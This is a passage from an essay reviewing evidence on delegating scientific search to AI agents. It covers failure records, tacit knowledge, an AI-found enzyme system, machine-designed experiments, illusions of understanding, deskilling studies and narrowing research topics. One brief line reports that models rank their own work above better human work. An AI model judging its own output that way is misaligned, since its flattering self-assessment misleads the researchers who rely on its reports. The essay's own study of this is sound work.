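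Agents misjudge the cause of a failure in both directions. The Epoch agent that gave up on a published technique blamed the idea when its own attempt was probably at fault. In *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), agents tended to make the opposite mistake. They played puzzles in which a legal move can make a level unsolvable without warning. When later moves stopped working, the agents mostly assumed they had misclicked. Even after being told that the level was lost, most restarted and reached another dead end, whether or not they had a memory of the failed attempt. One human player solved every set of levels, even though 52 of that player's 69 attempts at one game ended in an unsolvable position.

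Counting failures can make a poor record look more convincing. *SearchOS-V1* (2026) describes a system for online research that advises more strongly against retrying something the more often it has failed. That makes sense for a web page that won't load, but repeated failures of a hypothesis add evidence only if they don't share a cause. If the fertiliser fails two independent trials with ten pairs each, the chance that it works drops to 28 per cent, but the second failure adds almost nothing if the same corner of the field flooded both times.

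### Records that separate kinds of failure

Wang (2026), in *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch*, tests a more careful kind of record. After each failed attempt, a separate "curator" agent looks at the code and output and must classify the failure. In the agronomist's case, somebody may have applied the wrong bag (an implementation failure), the scales may have been faulty (measurement), the trial may have been too small (method), or the fertiliser may not work (hypothesis). The curator must also record how far the failure extends and whether to retry, change the method, narrow the claim or abandon the route. The next agent must accept or reject each entry and give a reason, so it can't just follow the list.

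On a set of scientific coding tasks, agents passed 31.6 per cent at the first attempt and the same share when they tried again without a record. With one record of dead ends, they passed 36.8 per cent. With a record summarising three failed rounds, they passed 47.4 per cent, compared with 44.7 per cent for agents that saw the code and output from the failed rounds. The percentages fit a set of 38 tasks, in which case agents with the summary passed one more task than agents with the code and output.

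Wang's more interesting test concerns where methods stop working. Agents first built up 58 records while simulating a system of equations for interacting waves and currents, along with simpler related systems. Other agents then tackled three new problems about the full system. They solved none without records, one with only the records of successes, and all three with only the records of failures. Some methods that worked on a simpler system broke down on the full one, and the records of failures showed where. But three problems are very few, and there were 43 records of failures and only 15 of successes, so part of the advantage may come from having more to read.

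Even a carefully written lesson can be wrong. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), agents drew lessons from earlier runs after being told only whether each run had succeeded. The team examined 355 cases in which an agent with lessons failed a task that it had solved all three times without them. A model that compared the runs traced 52 per cent of these failures to a lesson the agent had followed, most often one that was wrong. In one case, the lesson was that a task was finished once an object lay beside a lit lamp, although the run that the lesson came from showed otherwise.

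Lee and colleagues then linked each lesson to a summary and the full record of its original run, so that agents could check it. Average scores rose from 87.0 to 90.2, compared with 79.5 for agents with no lessons. The share of previously solved tasks that agents got wrong fell from 6.5 to 4.5 per cent. These were simulated household, science and shopping tasks, so the results may not apply to research. Still, they are a good reason to keep the full record of a run even when there is a good summary.

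### What written records leave out

Sometimes the original record doesn't contain the detail that matters. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) describes how British laboratories tried to build a new kind of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. Several of the people Collins spoke to had tried to build one from written sources alone, and none had succeeded. Those who did succeed had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or taken on someone from one. One group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, but it failed, and they gave up because they couldn't explain why.

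In an exploration graph, that copy would appear as a dead end, even though the design worked elsewhere. Collins later explained one common cause of such failures in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). People who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold a heavy capacitor close to the top electrode. People who had only a circuit diagram, which was correct but didn't show the length of the connecting lead, naturally put the capacitor on the bench. That made the lead too long for the laser to work.

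The laboratories with working lasers often didn't know which details mattered either. One of them supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and implied that the shape had to be very precise. A British laboratory found these electrodes impossible to make and lost perhaps six months. Another filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success.

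Collins, following Michael Polanyi, called this kind of skill tacit knowledge. It can take a long time to spread. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) reports that Western laboratories took about 20 years to repeat a Russian measurement of how long sapphire keeps vibrating. Collins attributes at least some of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

Delegated search avoids part of this problem when the experiments are programs. A saved copy of the code and settings includes details whose importance nobody has noticed, so the next investigator can repeat the experiment exactly. This isn't possible with experiments in a robotic laboratory, where an unrecorded detail, such as the length of a cable, may still affect the result.

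Researchers could easily tell whether the laser worked, because its beam could make the laboratory wall smoke. Collins found that physicists looking for gravitational waves in the 1970s had no such test. Because they disagreed about whether the waves were strong enough to detect, they also disagreed about whether a detector that picked up nothing was working properly, and a record of every failed attempt would not have settled that argument.

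### Failed reactions that taught chemists something

Some failures are easier to record. For *Machine-learning-assisted materials discovery using failed experiments* (Raccuglia, Elbert and colleagues, 2016), chemists and computer scientists at Haverford College used nearly 4,000 reactions that one laboratory had carried out over a decade, each an attempt to grow crystals of a particular family of compounds. Many had failed and were recorded only in unpublished notes, which the team had to transcribe, according to Physics Today's *Machine learning algorithm creates successful chemical reactions from failed experiments* (2016).

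The team described each reaction by nearly 300 properties and trained a model to predict which conditions would produce crystals. The team then tried new combinations of ingredients in the laboratory. Scientific American's *Lab Failures Turn to Gold in Search for New Materials* reports that the conditions the model recommended worked 89 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for those the chemists chose. According to ChemistryViews, the model did no worse on ingredients less like the ones it had trained on.

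These figures don't show how much the failures contributed, because the model also learned from successes, and the chemists' intuition came partly from years of failed reactions. But the failures must have been important, because a model trained only on successes can't learn to tell which reactions will fail.

The chemists' later findings matter more for human understanding. The model's predictions were hard to interpret, so the team used the model to produce a decision tree, a flowchart of simple questions about the ingredients. From the tree, they formed three hypotheses about what makes crystals grow. For example, charge density seemed critical for the largest organic ingredients. They also learned that polarizability, which measures how easily an electric field distorts a molecule's charge, mattered in a way they hadn't expected. The team then put the database online, and *Haverford College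 Researchers Mine Failed Experiments to Predict New Synthetic Materials Reactions* (Raber) reports that they hoped other laboratories would add their own failures.

This is probably the best evidence here that people can learn from a record of dead ends. Each failure had the same outcome, in that no suitable crystals formed, and the chemists recorded the conditions in a standard way. They also knew enough chemistry to turn a flowchart into hypotheses. An agent's search is much harder to summarise like this because each dead end may involve a different method and a different kind of failure.

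### Human readers

Very few studies have tested how people use records of an agent's search. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* warns that human experts may find long agent logs illegible, and that relying mainly on records designed for agents could weaken human oversight. Luo keeps failed branches in XScientist for people as well as agents, but he doesn't claim that its records lead to better discoveries.

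Diagrams may help if they are accurate. In *Graph of Trace* (2026), five experts assessed diagrams of agents' scientific work. Some diagrams showed links between independent branches, which made parallel work look like a sequence. A reader who wants to know why one explanation survived could wrongly conclude that the failure of one idea had led the agent to the next.

*Atlas* (2026) comes closer to the question, describing a controlled study in which people reviewed completed research runs through a chat interface, with or without a visual display. Among other things, participants rated whether they could tell which directions the agent had considered but not pursued, and why it had made its choices. These ratings measure how well people think they followed the search. To find out whether participants learned anything from the dead ends, researchers would have to ask them to predict where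 the surviving explanation fails or to design the next experiment.

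## Can researchers understand a result they did not work out?

People may misjudge how well they followed a search, and even those who followed it well may not understand what it found. Researchers disagree about where that understanding comes from. Some think people can study something that an agent found to work and come to understand it about as well as if they had found it themselves. Wen and colleagues did this even with the methods they called "alien".

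Others think researchers come to understand a result by searching for it themselves, because someone who has spent a year on wrong explanations knows why they are wrong. Jeannot comes close to this view. He thinks people who work together for many years learn from each other a sense of which results to trust, and that nobody can fully write it down.

If experts can come to understand a result they did not work out, they should eventually be able to explain it, apply it to new cases and say where it will fail. In a few fields, machines have been supplying such results for long enough to test this.

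### An enzyme system with no known function

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* reported that the company's agents had found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria, in a search with "only high-level direction from our scientists". The scientists told the agents to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.

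*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how one agent planned and ran each task while another reviewed it, and how the agents opened new tasks as they went. In 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, they collected about 200,000 clusters of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports for people to read. The discovery came from a side investigation, in which one agent was looking through the DNA next to an unusual enzyme and remarked that it could see repeats "by eye". Before reporting them, it checked how many there were, whether any known system had a similar layout, and whether anyone had already described them.

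The system, which Anthropic calls ART, consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 evenly spaced repeats. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. When one such virus infects a cell, it copies the repeats into short RNAs, which made up as much as 8 per cent of its RNA after 15 minutes. The virus therefore probably uses them for something, but the team still has to demonstrate any activity in the enzyme, and to find out whether these RNAs are what it acts on. When Anthropic updated its page on 28 October, it still described the function as unknown.

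Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues so far know more about how the agent noticed the pattern than about what the pattern does. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, they used the session transcripts to show that the agent had recognised the repeats by examining the DNA directly. They also traced this recognition to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. A good record of the search made this analysis possible, but it can't show what the enzyme does because no agent found out.

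Researchers can fail to understand a pattern even when they found it themselves, so it would be unfair to blame delegation for that. Japanese biologists noticed the CRISPR repeats in 1987, but no experiment showed that the repeats help bacteria resist viruses until 2007. MIT's McGovern Institute describes a more recent discovery by Feng Zhang's laboratory, the TIGR-Tas systems, which also have regularly spaced repeats and occur mostly in viruses that infect bacteria. Zhang's team used a language model trained on proteins to sort its candidates, yet could still say that the repeats encode an RNA guide. Understanding such a system seems to depend mostly on the work people do after someone notices it.

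Anthropic's scientists say that only a handful of known systems share ART's features, and that all of these can cut, copy or paste DNA. From this, one could hypothesize that the enzyme copies the short RNAs into DNA. A laboratory could test that by looking for the copies in infected cells.

It is disputed how much of this search people delegated. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, had worked on the system for four years, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026). He had also kept drafts of his dissertation on a private Claude account. He told CNN that Anthropic's result is "essentially the same finding" as his own, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). He doesn't allege that the company deliberately took his work, and thinks it more likely that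 prior knowledge and human direction played a larger part than "autonomous discovery" implies. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't see them. Mestre's work is unpublished, so outsiders can't yet compare his finding with Anthropic's.

The transcripts could show whether anyone intervened during the 21.5 hours, but they are less likely to show what the team already knew when it chose to search among reverse transcriptases. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the six people who wrote the preprint are senior molecular biologists. Specialists like these can read an agent's report and see what to test next, so ART is a favourable case for understanding a result afterwards. Even so, Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thinks most of the work is in getting from an "interesting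 pattern" to "useful knowledge".

### Machine designs that physicists explained later

Physicists have had longer to study the output of Mario Krenn's programs, which design experiments. In 2016 Krenn and colleagues in Vienna published MELVIN, which combined crystals, mirrors and other optical parts at random, calculated what each arrangement would do, and kept those that would produce a target kind of entanglement. When several photons are entangled, they share one quantum state, so a full description of one has to include the others.

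One design reached a target that Krenn thought was impossible with the available parts, and he suspected a bug. By analysing the design, the group instead found a general technique, which Krenn, Hochrainer and colleagues published in *Entanglement by Path Identity* (2017). In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. Place two crystals in a row. Each can emit a pair of photons, with both photons in a state called 0.
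2. Align them so that a pair from either crystal leaves along the same paths.
3. Between the crystals, add a device that changes state 0 to state 1.
4. Run the experiment so that only one pair comes out, and nothing could reveal which crystal emitted it.

The pair is then in the state

(|00⟩ + |11⟩) / √2

where |00⟩ means that both photons are in state 0 and |11⟩ that both are in state 1. The photons are entangled, although neither crystal emits entangled photons. Someone who understands this can see, without a calculation, that a third crystal and another device would add a |22⟩ term. That is the skill de Regt has in mind when he ties understanding to seeing a theory's consequences.

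Later in 2017, Krenn, Gu and Zeilinger drew such experiments as graphs, with the photon paths as dots and the crystals as lines between them. This let them use graph theorems to work out which entangled states the experiments can produce. Within about two years of publishing the program, the group had a theory that covered far more than the design it started from.

Gravitational-wave detectors were harder to explain. These instruments split laser light between long arms and measure the tiny changes in length that a passing wave causes. For *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2025), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari had a program called Urania choose and arrange the parts. Nobody has built one of its designs yet, but in simulations they could observe up to 50 times the volume of space that the best human design could. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so a detector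 with 50 times the volume would detect waves from about 3.7 times as far away.

Rana Adhikari told Quanta Magazine in 2025 that the program's early designs were a mess, with no sense of symmetry or beauty. One included a three-kilometre ring where light circulates before it reaches the sensor. The team took months to work out why the ring helped, eventually connecting it to ideas for reducing quantum noise that Russian theorists had developed decades earlier and nobody had tried. The team explained the ideas behind some of the best designs, and published 50 so that other physicists could study them.

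The physicists in these cases did come to understand the discoveries, but not just by reading the answer. An optical design is a list of parts that obey known equations, so a physicist can remove a mirror, recalculate and see what gets worse. This is hypothesis testing on a much smaller scale than the original search. People who think understanding comes from doing tests seem to be right, but the tests needn't be the ones that led to the discovery.

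That is encouraging for delegation when a finished result is quick to test. Removing one part of an enzyme requires a new laboratory experiment, so people may wait years for an explanation. The physicists had also spent much of their careers designing experiments by hand, so their success doesn't show that someone who had only supervised a program could have explained the ring.

Krenn's group has since tried to get answers that are easier to understand. For *Meta-Designing Quantum Experiments with Language Models* (2024), Arlt and colleagues trained a model to write a short Python program that produces designs for a family of experiments, instead of a single design. A physicist can read the program, find the rule it follows and extend it to larger experiments without another search.

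### Understanding that an AI can pass on

*On Scientific Understanding with Artificial Intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) describes three ways AI can help people understand the world. As a computational microscope, it shows them things that no instrument can measure, such as how each atom in a large molecule moves. As a source of inspiration, it draws attention to surprises, and people work out what they mean, as the Vienna group did with MELVIN's design. ART also fits this second category. As an agent of understanding, an AI would reach a new insight itself and explain it to people. In 2022 Krenn and colleagues knew of no system that had done this.

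To recognise one, they propose a test with a teacher, a student and a referee. The teacher, who may be a person or an AI, explains a theory and its consequences to a human student. The referee then questions the teacher and the student separately, in contexts that call for more than repeating the explanation. If the referee can't distinguish between their answers in quality, the teacher counts as having understood the theory.

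A textbook can help a student understand a theory without understanding anything itself, but it would fail this test because it can't answer the referee. The test might still be unfair to an AI that understands something but explains it badly, and a slow student could make any teacher fail. For anyone deciding whether to delegate a search, though, the student's performance matters most. If the student can handle unfamiliar cases, people have gained understanding, whether or not the AI has any.

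Jeannot compared AI-generated theories to chess engines, and a study of chess engines has come close to running the student's half. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2025), Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing itself, for concepts that human games rarely contain. They kept the concepts they could teach to a weaker program and chose chess positions that illustrated each one. Four grandmasters tried some of the positions and studied AlphaZero's moves, and all four then did better on new positions based on the same concepts.

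There was no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. But the grandmasters learned to use at least some of the concepts from examples, without any explanation in words and without having done the search over millions of games that produced them. Jeannot's analogy is therefore less discouraging than it looks, at least for top chess players.

### Three illusions

People can also think they understand a result when they don't. In *Artificial Intelligence and Illusions of Understanding in Scientific Research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) argue that scientists who rely on AI are prone to three such illusions. They worry that scientists could produce more while understanding less.

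People have an illusion of explanatory depth when they think they understand something in more detail than they do. The term comes from Rozenblit and Keil, who in 2002 asked people how well they understood zips, flush toilets and other everyday devices. People lowered their ratings after trying to write out how a device works. Other people's knowledge can produce the same illusion. In experiments that Sloman and Rabb published in 2016, people who read that scientists had explained a made-up phenomenon rated their own understanding of it higher, though they had learned nothing about the explanation. The effect disappeared if the scientists were keeping their explanation secret. Researchers who have an agent's full log might be especially prone to this illusion, because they know they can read the explanation.

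Someone under an illusion of exploratory breadth thinks a search has covered every hypothesis worth testing, when it has covered only those that suit the AI tools. The agronomist might believe that her agents have considered every way of improving a crop, when they have considered only treatments whose effects appear in the yield within a season. People are bad at noticing what a list leaves out. In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, and asked how often the cause would be one not shown. The average answer was about 8 per cent. Another group saw the diagram with several major causes removed, and their average answer should have risen to about 47 per cent but rose only to 14 per cent.

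An illusion of objectivity is the mistaken belief that an AI tool has no standpoint, or that it can represent every standpoint. The tool's results depend on the data it learned from and on its developers' choices. People may overlook this because they place extra trust in machines. Logg, Minson and Moore found in 2019 that people often changed their estimates more in response to the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than another person.

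Messeri and Crockett base their warning on earlier psychology research. They did not measure how often scientists who use AI have these illusions. Most of the experiments they draw on tested members of the public on unfamiliar topics, whereas a specialist checking a result in her own field has more to compare it with.

### Comprehension or confidence?

Later experiments support the worry about explanatory depth, with some important exceptions. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues showed people a model's answers with its explanations. People overestimated how often the answers were right, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. In Fernandes and colleagues' *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser* (2026), people who solved 20 logic problems with ChatGPT's help scored about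 3 points higher than people who had taken the test without it, but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points.

These studies measured confidence in answers, which isn't quite the same as understanding. Melumad and Yun (2025) came closer to measuring understanding by having people learn about a practical topic, such as planting a vegetable garden, from either a language model's summary or ordinary web links, and then write advice for a friend. Those who had used the summary wrote shorter and more generic advice, even when both groups had seen the same facts. But they also felt that they had learned less. Since they had some sense that their knowledge was shallower, this isn't a clear case of an illusion of understanding.

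AI explanations can also improve comprehension. Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared an AI tutor with well-taught classes in a Harvard physics course. Students learned more than twice as much from the tutor, as measured by tests afterwards, and took less time. The course's teachers had given the tutor worked solutions and told it to lead students through one step at a time, but in delegated search nobody can supply the worked solution in advance. In Queen and colleagues' trial, which is closer to research, reviewers who could question an audit agent also got better at finding errors.

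How people use an explanation probably matters more than whether it comes from an AI. Education research also supports a modest version of the view that people come to understand by searching for answers themselves. Sinha and Kapur (2021) combined 53 studies that compared students who tried to solve problems before instruction with students who were taught first. Those who tried first usually failed, but they later showed better conceptual understanding, by about a third of a standard deviation on average. They learned the right answer from a teacher, but their own attempts had prepared them for it.

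A researcher could get some of this benefit by working on a problem for just a day or two before opening the agent's result. Some will already have done much more. Jeannot mentions the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had worked on a combinatorics problem for several weeks before Claude solved it in a few hours. Someone in that position knows what makes the problem hard and can see how the solution handles the difficulty.

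There is less evidence on the other two illusions. The enzyme search gives some reason for optimism about breadth. Yoon and colleagues argue that ordinary software finds only the kinds of novelty someone has specified in advance, and their agent found something no one had specified. But someone reading the 19 reports can't tell which oddities the agents saw and passed over. On objectivity, Epoch's finding that models rank their own work above better human work shows that AI judges aren't neutral, but not how many scientists believe they are.

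### Checking that someone understands

People's sense of their own understanding is unreliable, so it makes sense to test what they understand. One way is to ask them to predict the result in a new case before anyone has the data. Suppose agents report that a fertiliser works by helping soil hold water. An agronomist could study the report, then predict for each of six new fields whether the fertiliser will raise the yield. If each outcome were equally likely, she would have less than a 2 per cent chance of guessing all six correctly.

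The new fields have to differ from the ones the agents used in some way that matters, such as drainage. Otherwise she could succeed by assuming that the earlier results will repeat. She should also give her reasons, since a statistical model can make good predictions without anybody understanding the soil. She should write down her predictions without asking the agents, or the test will measure their understanding instead of hers.

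An oral defence can probe more, because an examiner can ask why she rejected the nitrogen explanation, what result would change her mind, or what would happen if she left out a step, and can follow up on a vague answer. Heidari and Mohseni want more questioning of this kind, and it is probably the best available way to find out whether a researcher understands a verified finding. But it takes time, and the examiner must know the subject well enough to recognise a bad answer.

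STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying a less demanding version. Its programme committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each submission to the 2027 conference needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors may delegate the research to AI as long as one of them can give this explanation.

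The video should expose authors who can't follow their own papers at all. It's a much weaker test than an oral defence, because an author can rehearse a script that an AI wrote, and nobody can interrupt with a question. But STOC's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice the usual number, and questioning one author of each for 20 minutes would take 555 hours. The committee could question a random sample instead, which might be enough to make authors prepare.

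Even a good explanation can leave a large part of a result unexplained, as the four-colour theorem shows. Appel and Haken's strategy is easy enough to describe. They assumed that some map needs five colours and considered the smallest such map. They listed well over a thousand arrangements of neighbouring regions and showed that this map would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then showed, for each arrangement, that a map containing it needs five colours only if some smaller map does too. That contradicts the assumption that the map was the smallest, so no map needs five colours.

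In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a fully computer-checkable version of the proof of the four colour theorem, which removed most of the remaining doubt about its correctness. The mathematician William Thurston had argued in 1994 that people objected less out of doubt than because they wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true. An author could explain Appel and Haken's strategy clearly in a video and answer hard questions about it, but would still have trouble saying why four colours are enough, other than that every case on the list works out.

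## What happens to researchers' skills and range of questions

An oral defence can show whether someone understands a result, but only if the examiner can recognise a bad answer. Today's examiners mostly learned to recognise one by running tests themselves and working out why some failed. If agents take over those tests, younger researchers may get less of that practice, even if the agents never make a mistake. Delegation could also narrow the range of hypotheses a field tests, however well it tests each one.

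### Learning with an assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half of them, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that could write complete, correct solutions. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks, then took a quiz without AI. The quiz tested whether they could explain the library's main ideas, read code and find errors, since these are the skills needed to supervise an AI that writes the code. It didn't ask them to write code themselves.

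According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, people with the assistant averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, compared with 67 per cent for those without it. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. People with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Shen and Tamkin think people without the assistant learned more because they had to fix more of their own errors. They typically ran into three, compared with one for people with the assistant, and some of these errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works. Screen recordings also showed that people used the assistant in very different ways:

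| How people used the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asked for code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions and ended by handing over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 |
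| Repeatedly asked the assistant to check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

People chose how to use the assistant, so the high scorers may already have been better or more curious programmers. The groups are also very small. The overall gap between people with and without the assistant is much better evidence, because access to it was assigned at random.

Finding errors in code is much like judging an agent's experiment. Meiklejohn had to notice that his agent had split up pairs of recordings instead of the recordings themselves, and someone who had never debugged such a program might have missed it. But Shen and Tamkin measured only an hour's learning, immediately afterward, so their experiment can't show what happens to judgment that takes years to develop, or whether experienced people lose skills they already have. They didn't test whether agents reduce learning more than chat assistants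 do, but they expect this because agents leave people with less to do, and it seems likely.

Students can lose out in the same way. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of the evidence on how AI affects learning, describes a randomised experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with about a thousand high-school students. Those who could use GPT-4 freely did 48 per cent better on practice problems than students without it, but 17 per cent worse on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. School exams have known answers, so the trial is weak evidence about how AI affects the ability to judge new research. But it does show that students can perform well with AI without learning, and a supervisor might not notice this in a student whose agents produce good results.

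### Do experts lose skills?

The best-known evidence that experts lose skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish clinics that had started using AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. Doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before the change and 22.4 per cent afterwards, according to HMP Global Learning Network. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, calls this a "signal" that needs further testing, because other things may have changed between the two periods.

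Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. They counted the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
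| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the periods before and after AI. But both studies are consistent with a modest loss of skill. A fall in the experienced doctors' true detection rate from 28 to 24 per cent would be within the Norwegian study's margin of error, and an equally large drop in the odds of finding a growth would be within the Polish study's. The Norwegian measure also left out the smallest growths, which doctors might stop looking for because AI is especially good at catching them.

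The less experienced doctors didn't keep their gains once the AI was gone. It's unclear whether they would have learned more without it, because three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase and there was no comparison group that never used AI. A study of only six doctors was more hopeful. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that those who had trained with AI did better on quality measures when they later worked independently.

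We can't infer much about researchers from this. Spotting a growth is a quick visual skill, while judging an experiment requires reasoning about what else could explain the result. The doctors also kept doing every colonoscopy themselves, whereas a researcher who delegates a search may stop running experiments. The evidence is fairly good that beginners learn less when AI does the work, but much weaker that experts forget what they know.

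### AI as a coach

AI can help people build skills if they do the practising themselves. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a trial in which 968 people practised communicating with empathy while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, enough to move someone from the middle of a group to about the top sixth.

The gains in schools have been smaller. In Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), a trial of its own tool with 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone, mathematics scores rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation. *One Click Away* reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee schools, where an AI tutor and practice exercises together raised scores by less than a tenth of a standard deviation a year. Pupils gain about as much from the same exercises without AI. Nearly all the pupils in the Tennessee trial tried the tutor,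 but they rarely discussed mathematics with it in any depth.

Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* that an AI tutor is most useful when it turns mistakes into chances to learn, although the gains on later tests were only marginally significant. This fits Shen and Tamkin's view that people learn by fixing their own errors.

Surgery is closer to research because trainees have traditionally learned it by working beside an expert. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* combines four studies of simulated operations, with a total of 268 participants. Trainees taught by AI scored slightly higher than those taught by experts, but the evidence has low certainty. A program can also detect a trainee's mistake immediately in a simulation, while a researcher may wait years to learn that a result was wrong.

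### A narrower range of topics

AI may also affect which questions people ask. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024, accepted for publication by Nature) analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. The researchers trained a language model to detect AI use from papers' titles and abstracts, and found 310,957 papers that used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI became project leaders 1.37 years sooner.

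To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar topics lie close together. They took samples of papers that used AI and papers that did not, and measured the diameter of the region each sample covered. The AI papers covered a region 4.63 per cent smaller. This was true in all six sciences and in more than 70 per cent of over 200 subfields.

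Papers that cited a given AI paper covered a slightly wider range of topics than papers that cited a non-AI one, so the narrowing didn't come from each AI paper leading to a narrower line of research. But papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22 per cent less often, which suggests that many groups were following the same popular work without building on each other's. Some were probably duplicating research without knowing it.

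Because AI papers make up only 0.75 per cent of the total, their narrower range has so far made little difference to science as a whole. Hao and colleagues also can't show that AI caused the narrowing or the career benefits, and most of the papers used older methods rather than language models. Their most likely explanation still applies to agents. AI use was concentrated in areas with plenty of data, and a topic's popularity and funding made almost no difference. Agents also need something to measure, and they do best when a program can score the result. If the agronomist has daily drone images of her crops but only a few samples of the fungi around their roots, she will find it much easier to give agents questions about leaves than about fungi.

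*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds that papers using AI tend to be more novel, particularly when researchers adapt AI creatively to their own field. This is consistent with Hao and colleagues' findings, because papers can each combine ideas in an unusual way and still all be about the same topic.

### Twelve models, similar hypotheses

Asking several different AI systems for ideas adds less variety than people might expect. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had each of 12 leading models from four companies propose ten new hypotheses to extend each of 102 papers in materials science and biology.

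Bisht and colleagues scored how similar the hypotheses were in meaning, with 1 for the most similar. For the materials papers, hypotheses from different companies' models had an average similarity of 0.64, not far below the 0.72 for repeated answers from the same model. The researchers also estimated how many distinct ideas each set contained, counting ten identical hypotheses as one idea and ten completely different ones as ten. Ten hypotheses from one model amounted to 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from ten different models to only 3.6. For the biology papers, the figures were 2.6 and 3.1.

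Some similarity was inevitable because all the hypotheses had to extend the same paper. The comparison included only models, so it doesn't show whether ten scientists would have had more varied ideas. But it suggests that a laboratory can't get much more variety just by subscribing to more models.

Bisht and colleagues suspect that training models to give answers people prefer makes those answers less varied, because people tend to prefer familiar ideas. They also blame the scientific literature, which leaves out most failures and much practical knowledge. Their experiment fits both explanations but doesn't test either.

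### Why a community gains from spreading out

Similar hypotheses are a problem even if they are all sensible. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher showed that a scientific community can do better if some of its members work on an idea that everyone thinks is probably wrong.

Suppose ten laboratories want to find out how the agronomist's fertiliser works. There is a 60 per cent chance that it helps soil hold water, and a 40 per cent chance that it supplies nitrogen. Each laboratory working on the right explanation has a 30 per cent chance of proving it, independently of the others. If n laboratories work on water and the rest on nitrogen, the chance that somebody succeeds is:

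P(success) = 0.6 · (1 − 0.7ⁿ) + 0.4 · (1 − 0.7¹⁰⁻ⁿ)

If all ten laboratories work on water, the chance is 58 per cent. If six work on water and four on nitrogen, it rises to 83 per cent, because the tenth laboratory on water adds very little, while the first on nitrogen covers a possibility nobody else is testing.

But if every laboratory picks the more likely explanation, all ten will work on water. Kitcher argued that ambition can help prevent this. A scientist who wants credit has a reason to avoid a crowded topic, where someone else will probably make the discovery first. If each laboratory working on the right explanation is equally likely to get the credit, the ten will settle at seven on water and three on nitrogen. Their chance of success is then 81 per cent, close to the best possible.

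Agents have no careers to advance, so they lack this reason to spread out. Copies of one model that see the same evidence will tend to make the same choice, which is probably part of why the agents in Wen and colleagues' study mostly used the same few approaches.

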